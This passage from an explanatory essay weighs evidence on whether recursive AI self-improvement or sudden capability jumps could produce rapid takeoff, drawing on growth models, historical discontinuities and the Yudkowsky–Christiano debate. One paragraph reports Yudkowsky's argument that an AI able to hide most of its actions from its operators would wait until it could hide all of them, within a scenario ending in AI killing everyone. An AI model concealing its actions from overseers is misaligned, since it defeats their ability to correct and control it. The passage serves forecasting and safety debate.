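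The test also distinguishes between only two possibilities. Li and colleagues analyse a third in the same paper, a loop with a fixed delay. Its growth accelerates but never goes vertical, and an observer looking for a singularity could easily mistake that acceleration for one.

Because we can learn so little from the growth curve, Ord would also look at the loop itself. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and its later training on checkable problems. If those times were falling, it would be important to know how much further they could fall. Near the threshold, though, small differences determine the outcome, and measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect them.

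Self-improvement could be dangerous even if the growth curve never goes vertical. Suppose that A(t) is the path capability would have taken with human researchers alone, and that AI makes all the research ten times as fast. Capability then follows A(10t). If the curve was exponential before, it still is, and it never reaches a singularity. But Ord points out that each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, with many of the same dangers as a real explosion. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance unless their own work sped up too, and a company six months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to five years of progress at the old pace.

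## Is the feedback from AI into AI research strong enough to sustain itself?

How long self-improvement continues depends on how much a one-unit gain in AI models' capability adds to the capability of their successors, which the growth equations leave open. If it adds enough, each improvement leads to the next, and progress accelerates even without more researchers or chips. Otherwise, AI still speeds up research, but the gains shrink with each round.

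Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated that number from the little data available. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are university economists. They found that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. The estimate is rough, and changing a single input can reverse the conclusion.

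### How the loop works

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can make progress speed up, without growth in human labour or computing power. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because progress can still slow down if each discovery is harder to make than the one before. Good, by contrast, wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

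Forecasting that AI research will be automated is therefore different from forecasting that AI progress will accelerate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. When METR asked in 2025 whether effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8 percent.

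The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 in seven years.

The direct effect of higher efficiency is usually to make new ideas harder to find, as in Jones's model. But higher efficiency also produces more capable models, which help researchers find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this second effect the core feedback loop.

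They measure each link with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Let d be the direct effect of efficiency on the speed of discovery, c the effect of efficiency on capability, and u the effect of capability on the speed of discovery. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

d + u × c > 1

Suppose d is 0.4, c is 0.8 and u is 0.5. The total, d + cu, is then 0.8, so a 1 percent rise in efficiency speeds up discovery by only 0.8 percent, and the percentage growth rate falls. If models become useful enough to raise u to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and growth accelerates. This total is the exponent r in the standard growth equation, but here it can change as research changes. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, d alone has been well below 1, so any acceleration in AI would probably have to come from the loop through capability.

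### Where the 15 percent threshold comes from

Nobody has measured u. To get closer to measuring it, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments combine into a single quantity, research effort. The condition is then that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: how much efficiency rises with effort, how much effort rises with capability, and how much capability rises with efficiency.

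Past growth gives a rough estimate of the return on research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, according to a 2024 estimate, while staff and experimental computing power have each grown about threefold a year. So 1 percent more effort has come with about 1 percent more efficiency. Capability is measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. A 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI, and a tenfold rise adds about 15.

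These two values give the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. If developers make their algorithms 1 percent more efficient, they gain 0.065 points. Those 0.065 points must then raise research effort by 1 percent, which produces another 1 percent of efficiency. Each full point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive. The choice of index doesn't affect the result, because on a scale with smaller points, each point would have to raise research effort by proportionally less.

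To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Studies had not then established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

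At 9 percent, a 1 percent improvement in efficiency leads to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. So even below the threshold, the loop would more than double the effect of whatever people put into research. If each 1 percent improvement led to a further 0.9 percent instead of 0.56, the total would be ten times the original improvement. Progress could therefore become extraordinarily fast before the loop reached the threshold, but only while people kept adding researchers or chips.

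Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It is self-reported and describes the engineers' own tasks, while research also depends on experiments that AI may not speed up. But the average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If the whole gain had come in the last nine points, the rate over those nine would be at the threshold. One sign of such a rise comes from Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

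The return on effort is also uncertain. A 2026 estimate covering the entire training process puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. That figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9 percent. But this assumes that research effort still only triples each year, and it may be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

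Spending data could provide another test. If a company allocates its budget well, AI's share of research spending indicates how much the research depends on AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite work from 2023 which implies that one more ECI point has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same AI. For one point to raise total research effort by 15 percent, AI would have to account for at least half of research spending, and perhaps all of it. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments.

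### Can more thinking replace more chips?

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people or machines to think of them. If AI supplied a hundred times as much thinking and the supply of chips stayed fixed, the effect would depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing and designing them more carefully. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like taxis and drivers, and more of one is of little use without more of the other.

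Suppose thinking and computing power matter equally at the start. If σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by about 30. If σ is 1, it multiplies effort by 10. If σ is 0.5, effort doesn't quite double, and no amount of further thinking can take it past double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this to an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when the gains from extra effort exceed the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, so an explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

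Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a 1 percent change in relative prices leads a company to change its ratio of computing power to staff by more than 1 percent, σ is above 1. Their estimate was 2.58.

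But raw computing power may be the wrong thing to count. An idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and these need more computing power as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

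| Sample or method | σ, counting raw computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. This description fits the near-frontier experiments. For raw computing power, however, calculating prices differently is enough to lower σ to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 in their own theory.

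Their data on research computing power are also weak. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio would not affect either estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but either could be badly off if it changed. Assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which leaves the second method little to measure except changes in staff numbers. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10 percent.

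Other evidence suggests that chips matter. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training was about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and about 1.5 times a year for small ones. If better algorithms mainly help large models, a software explosion would stall without enough chips to train large models. But companies may have found such algorithms because they were buying more chips every year and looking for ways to use them. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, though nobody knows how much it would find.

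The same uncertainty affects claims that AI progress is already accelerating. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but sceptics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* replied that the company's spending on computing was growing even faster.

AI companies could learn much more about σ by randomly giving some research teams more staff and others more computing power, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

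### The work that people still do

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 percent of the work a hundred times as fast. The automated part now takes 0.9 days and the work people still do takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only make it 10 times as fast. But if AI could do 99 percent of the work at the same hundredfold speed, the project would take about two days and run about 50 times as fast.

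So both the share of the work that AI can do and how fast it does it matter. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026) models both in AI research. More capable AI can take over more tasks, while more efficient AI gets more work out of each chip on the tasks it already does. The paper finds that a software explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other.

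He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is on the borderline. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. That percentage assumes the model is right and reflects only uncertainty about its inputs, so it isn't quite the probability of an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Similar limits apply inside the training process. If two procedures each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, it cannot cut the total by more than half. Some procedures also have a natural ceiling. For example, software that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can at most double in speed.

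Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to come in spurts, speeding up while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slowing down until AI can help with the others. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as reducing the cost of running a finished model, and less with new model designs.

The feedback loop needs only the abilities that are useful in AI research. If those improve faster than the abilities needed in most other jobs, AI research could accelerate while its effect on the wider economy did not. Progress in the research abilities might still spread to the others, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

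### Harder ideas and missing data

Chips are a standard example of "fishing out". By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years (Moore's law) took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it does little to rule out an explosion. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, or roughly five times for each doubling of researchers. If better chips had automatically brought proportionally more researchers, as they might when AI does the research, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

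The returns appear to be lower in AI software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that each doubling of cognitive work produces 1.2 doublings of software progress, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress again accelerates only if this number is above 1, so the range includes both a rapid explosion and one that soon fades. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, similarly compares the speed of software progress with growth in the number of researchers behind it.

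The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noah Smith's summary on his blog Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress takes more research spending. Their model also suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which they think makes an explosion less likely. The history of chips shows why this doesn't settle the question. Smith says the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

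Good's original argument omits that comparison. Machines could become better than people at designing machines and still make smaller and smaller improvements. If the first machine makes a 10 percent improvement, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, even an infinite sequence compounds to a total gain of only about 21 percent. A sceptic can therefore accept that machines will be better designers than people and still reject the explosion. Sustained acceleration over many orders of magnitude would be extraordinary in any field, so it is reasonable to ask for measured returns as well as a logical argument for the feedback loop. Davidson and his co-authors have tried to measure these returns, but the range of their estimates extends well below 1.

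Data may be another constraint. Some researchers think much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as carefully filtered text or new exercises for models to practise on. An AI system could not easily become good at running a company or treating patients without practice or records of how experts do it, and many of those records don't exist. Simulations help only if someone can judge whether their results are right. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks automation will solve much of this problem. In a passage Smith quotes, he predicts AI engineers will build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today. That is easiest to imagine for programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

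### Software improves faster than factories

AI can improve AI through chips as well as software. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other programs. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates.

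| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model, less for later adjustments | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | About 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | 10^5 times, using energy available on Earth |

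The percentages assume that AI has already automated the relevant work, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Chip production gets the highest figure because robots that can build everything needed for more robots double their output when they double in number. If they also improve their own technology, output more than doubles. Software gets a lower figure because twice as many researchers may not make twice as many discoveries.

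The loop most likely to accelerate is therefore also the slowest. Suppose each turn of a loop doubles the amount of AI research, and a turn takes three months in software but three years in chip production. After three years, the software loop has doubled the research 12 times, to about 4,100 times its original amount, while the chip production loop has doubled it once. So a sudden rise is more likely to come from software than from hardware, even though Forethought gives software a lower chance of sustaining an acceleration.

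Forethought also expects companies to automate software research first, because it takes place entirely on computers and AI companies can study their own workflows and collect the data they need. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that engineers pass to one another. Running a chip factory without people would also require much better robots.

These loops could combine in several ways. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion increases effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and later growth depends on hardware. In another, software and chip design together are not enough to sustain an explosion. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up gradually as robots build more factories, until effective compute, or a similar measure, doubles every few months or faster. People would see the factories going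 up years before growth became extreme.

Revenue can create a weaker version of the hardware loop even before robots build factories. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next models better. When Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops, acceleration can sustain itself even if algorithms alone wouldn't be enough. But the loops depend on electricity, investors and public consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

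### What the two sides disagree about

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9 and 15 percent imply that less than a doubling would be enough. But their 9 percent depends on the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains applied to the same 16 ECI points, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. The disagreement between sceptics and optimists could therefore be mainly about how useful AI is to researchers, rather than about the formula.

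Naam cites OpenAI's records of its models' performance on the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. He contrasts this with METR's estimate that Mythos Preview could complete 80 percent of three-hour coding tasks. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but a model that often needs help with a 15-minute task is far from able to run a months-long research project alone. This is good evidence that full automation hasn't arrived. It is weaker evidence about the current strength of the feedback, because a tool that needs frequent correction can still save its user a lot of time.

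In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam also doubts that huge numbers of AI agents would make up for the weaknesses of each one. He says that running many agents in parallel solves more problems in less time but helps much less with harder problems. He argues that forecasts of an explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have shown.

METR found a similar pattern when it paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns diminished much more slowly for human programmers, whose labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, which quickly takes all the low-hanging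 fruit and achieves little when sent back to the same trees.

These results are about spending more on the same model, while the core feedback loop depends on how much more capable the next model can be. Patel expects it to be much more capable. He points out that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, yet by 2026 OpenAI was reporting an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He thinks AI research shares the features that made this possible, because software can check the answers and there are many overlooked improvements that reward persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields. He also estimates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

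The analogy with mathematics is strongest for research that needs only small experiments. Software can check a formal proof with little computation, but the only sure way to test a new training method is to train a model with it. If results from small models reliably hold for large ones, AI can practise on thousands of small experiments and may improve as quickly as it did in mathematics. But if researchers have to test their best ideas on models near the size of the largest, an AI that works 50 times as fast will spend most of its time waiting for chips.

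## Could AI capability jump without self-improvement?

AI capability could jump without a feedback loop. Human researchers could discover a much better method, or a steadily improving system could pass some threshold and suddenly become useful. Both have happened in other technologies, and their history gives a starting estimate of how likely a jump is in AI.

### How often technologies jump

The most thorough count is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group's researchers collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress from acquaintances, web searches and a public bounty. Where they could find data, they chose measures such as the length of the longest bridge span, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21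 areas.

For each new record, they worked out how long the old trend would have taken to reach it. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend rather than a noisy or sparse one.

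*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Twelve of the trends had at least one such jump. In an average year, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of one, but these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

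Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace lists several possible reasons, including newly discovered physics, a sudden increase in spending, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material to work. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer objects to crediting the physics alone, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was part of the work. Another replies that people who look for such patterns choose the measure and the time window to fit a story.

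The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a different sort of jump. It was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner and about 350 years ahead of the old trend, even though planes had been getting faster gradually. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed for liners a few years later, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean. Once planes had the range, 16 years of gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. Grace notes that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

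The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. How large a jump that was depends on the trend used for comparison. If ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But the sizes of British warships fitted a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes didn't keep following the hyperbola, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

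AI Impacts warns that its figure of 12 trends in 38, or 32 percent, is at best an upper bound, because its researchers went looking for jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. He judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had a big jump at some point. He guessed that about a third of those would count as large and robust on closer study, which gives roughly 10 percent of technologies. He worked quickly, relying mostly on Wikipedia entries and his own judgment. He raised the figure to 30 percent for AI, partly because of the language model GPT-3, and admitted that he had no principled method for doing so.

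The only two AI trends in the AI Impacts study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years. But AI progresses so quickly that a jump could be very large and still fall short of ten years. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a method ten years ahead of the trend would have to be about 59,000 times as efficient as the one before it. A method two years ahead would be nine times as efficient, which would change the industry, but the study wouldn't count it. A commenter on Sempere's post similarly calculates that a secret trillion-dollar project, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, would have been less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power at the time.

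The study also found far more jumps in isolated features than in broader measures. The 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. For instance, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War fired 25 miles into the air, up from an earlier record of about one mile, but it was inaccurate, fired a small payload, and had little military value. A sudden gain on a single AI benchmark could be equally unimportant.

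### A single key insight

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also reviewed reasons AI might be more likely to jump than other technologies. It found none convincing but called the question open. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. AI Impacts wrote the review before finishing its historical count, when it had verified only about five jumps of ten years or more, so some of its scepticism rests on a lower base rate than the one it later found.

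Bostrom's scenario of a single missing insight would be more likely if one simple algorithm accounted for most of intelligence. People who think intelligence is that simple point out that evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, and that playing a game like Go may take much the same thinking as solving other problems.

AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps have still been rare. To persuade it, someone would have to show that intelligence is an unusually simple invention and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Nuclear fission is probably the best counterexample, because a single discovery in physics made a new source of energy available. But nobody has identified a comparable discovery in AI research.

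The insight might also be a new architecture, meaning a new design for the network inside an AI system. Almost all of today's language models use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Paul Christiano doubts that its arrival would be noticeable on a chart of translation quality over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a jump is much more likely, stresses that later systems can depend completely on an innovation that made little difference on any chart when it first appeared. Both can be right, because a new architecture may start out only slightly better than the old one, or even worse, and still have far more room for improvement.

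Superconductors developed in much this way. They conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, which researchers want to be as high as possible. In 1986 researchers found a surprising new family of ceramic superconductors, but the first one was only modestly ahead of the trend. A related material discovered the next year was 140 years ahead of it. From then on, the record temperature rose by about 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.4 before. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends that AI Impacts studied, and in 14 of those, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards than before.

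A new architecture can also change the kind of system people use without a large jump in performance. Much of the field abandoned its earlier methods because of AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Yet Grace puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend in error rates, and that trend went back only two years. Someone who watched only the error rates could have missed that years of work on the older methods were losing their value.

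### A threshold like the one between apes and humans

Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards and have very similar brains, though human brains are larger. Yet only humans have built nuclear reactors. Some people conclude that intelligence has a threshold, below which a mind can do little and above which a small improvement makes an enormous difference. If so, an AI system slightly larger than the last one might suddenly be able to do far more.

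AI Impacts thinks this argument is weak because evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, not for their ability to do science. It isn't obvious that early humans were much better at surviving and reproducing than other apes. A process that had selected for human achievements might have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was somewhat worse at science than humans are. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to individual intelligence.

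Yudkowsky replies that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved to make hand axes and outwit rivals turned out to be capable of nuclear physics, after fairly few genetic changes. At least one small change in design can therefore produce a huge gain in general ability, and AI researchers might stumble on another.

Christiano accepts that humans pulled ahead suddenly, but he thinks AI development would differ from evolution. In his view, chimpanzees are bad at science because evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. AI developers want useful systems, so if general ability is useful, he expects them to look for it early and accept losses elsewhere to get it. The first general systems would then be weak.

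AI Impacts makes a related economic argument about thresholds. Suppose a gun that fires slightly faster than 500 metres per second is worth a hundred times as much as one that fires slightly slower. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to build the faster one. The speed of guns might jump, but buyers would get little more for their money. Nuclear weapons may be an example, because they were vastly more powerful for their weight but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive effect.

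This argument works only if people can anticipate the threshold. Yudkowsky imagines an investor who breeds animals for speed and would have backed cheetahs over early humans, who ran slowly and gave no sign that their descendants would build cars. The ape comparison is good evidence that such thresholds can exist, but much weaker evidence that a whole industry would fail to notice one in a technology it was testing and selling every day.

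### Computing power that is already waiting

A better method could also cause a jump if there were already plenty of chips to run it on. AI Impacts discusses this in terms of three uses of computing power: searching for a good design, training a system with that design, and running the trained system. The search probably takes the most and running the system takes the least. So by the time researchers found a design for AGI, they might have enough computing power to train it quickly and run an enormous number of copies.

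AI Impacts answers that most software can be copied quickly onto existing computers. A developer who writes a better music player can install it on millions of computers overnight, but those computers already have players that are almost as good. Copying a new system widely causes a jump in overall capability only if the system is already much better than the one it replaces. Existing chips would therefore make such a jump larger, but wouldn't create one.

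If developers could greatly improve the best systems just by adding more chips, they would already be doing so. A sudden gain would therefore require some change, such as a new method that could use chips in a way the old one couldn't.

Yudkowsky thinks a jump without self-improvement is quite likely. He expects the decisive innovation to turn some part of the problem from "can't realistically be done at all" into something that only takes a lot of computing power. In one of his scenarios, a research group publishes what looks like a 20 percent improvement in training. Another company then discovers that the technique lets its own system, for the first time, keep learning as it works. The company already has the hardware to exploit this.

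In his reply, he identifies the real weakness in the comparison with music players. The chips already available matter little when a new method replaces one that works almost as well, but if no earlier method worked, the first version can run at full scale immediately. This risk grows as developers buy more chips for language models, provided the new method can use them. It would be much smaller if the method needed different hardware, because someone would first have to design and manufacture that hardware.

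### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Christiano's fullest case for continuity is his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In September 2021, Yudkowsky replied to it at length, section by section, and the two then debated it. Yudkowsky's institute published the transcript that November (MIRI, 2021).

Christiano's main principle is that it's usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If the worse version is almost as valuable and many people are trying, someone will build it first. He therefore expects AI that transforms the world over several years to arrive before AI that can do so in months. He made this measurable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also expects AI that is mediocre at research to speed up the field for years before any AI is excellent at research.

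Yudkowsky agrees that there will be worse versions but doubts that they will have much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started its chain reaction, it was almost able to sustain one. If each generation of neutrons in a reactor is 0.999 times as large as the one before, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, and the reaction dies out. In a nearly identical reactor where the factor is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many neutrons as at the start.

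He makes the same point about an AI system that wants to hide its actions from its operators. If it could hide only 95 percent of them, it would have a reason to wait until it could hide them all before acting, so a small gain in ability might lead to a sudden change in behaviour. He also expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep early AI from having much effect on the economy. In his main scenario, economic growth stays at around 5 percent a year until an AI system kills everyone.

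Christiano thinks he could be wrong. He puts the chance that output will double within a year without first doubling over four years at about 30 percent, and the chance of something like Yudkowsky's scenario at 10 to 20 percent.

Christiano and Yudkowsky each named evidence that would count against his own view. Christiano said he would be seriously troubled if a major AI application came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working. The more important the application, the fewer such examples it would take to trouble him. Yudkowsky found it harder to name anything, because his view implies that most of the future is unpredictable. But when Christiano described companies investing trillions in AI research and massively expanding chip production before any takeover, Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" by his model.

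Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a real test of their disagreement in November 2021, when researchers published EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. MuZero, an earlier program from a different group, had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky first suggested that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. But the apparent 2,000-fold gain was an overestimate, because MuZero had reached a higher level of play and wasn't designed to learn from so little data. A better estimate was about fourfold. Christiano pointed out that the field had probably improved fourfold and then twofold in the preceding years, so another fourfold gain was not unusual. DeepMind then published similar results. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain in two years was ordinary progress and that Christiano had won the point.

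This was a small win for Christiano on a benchmark that few people cared about, but it shows how easily a steady improvement can look like a huge jump when someone compares figures from two different tests.

Coding assistants are a more important case. In 2021, Christiano predicted that bad ones would come first, then slightly better ones, and that they would greatly speed up programming before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. That has largely happened, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting large gains. But Yudkowsky had also said that primitive systems would be able to write simple games before the dangerous ones arrived. So useful early products, which Christiano's view predicts, are also compatible with Yudkowsky's.

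Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about where transformative AI will come from. Christiano told Yudkowsky that his own argument depends on it coming from a crowded field, in which many well-funded groups are already pursuing nearly the same idea. He accepts that large leaps are possible in a neglected field. His argument is strong if the decisive method comes from improving the systems that every major company already sells, but much weaker if it comes from a small group working on something the others have dismissed.

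### Abilities that seem to emerge suddenly

Language models are a more direct test of whether smooth improvement can produce sudden abilities. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 with about ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier model, which had appeared only a few months before. Sempere found no sign of a jump in how well it predicted text. Commenters on his post explained that OpenAI had spent more on a larger model, which improved about as much as the known scaling law implied. Another commenter replied that GPT-3 could still have jumped in some more important ability, such as reasoning or writing code.

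In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues claimed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such jumps happen regularly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, models did barely better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved rapidly.

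In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these sudden rises came from how researchers scored the answers. If an answer to a sum counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right scores the same as one that guesses. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also created apparent emergence in image-processing networks just by choosing a stricter scoring rule.

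Their reply explains many of the curves but doesn't prove that every ability develops smoothly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the results fell into two distinct groups, models that learned the ability and models that didn't. The proportion that learned it rose gradually with model size, but a developer who trained only one model of each size could see a real and sudden leap in ability from one size to the next.

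Developers usually train their largest models only once, so even if they knew the exact chance that a training run would produce a given ability, they might not know whether the next model would have it until they had trained and tested that model.

### When the whole task has to work

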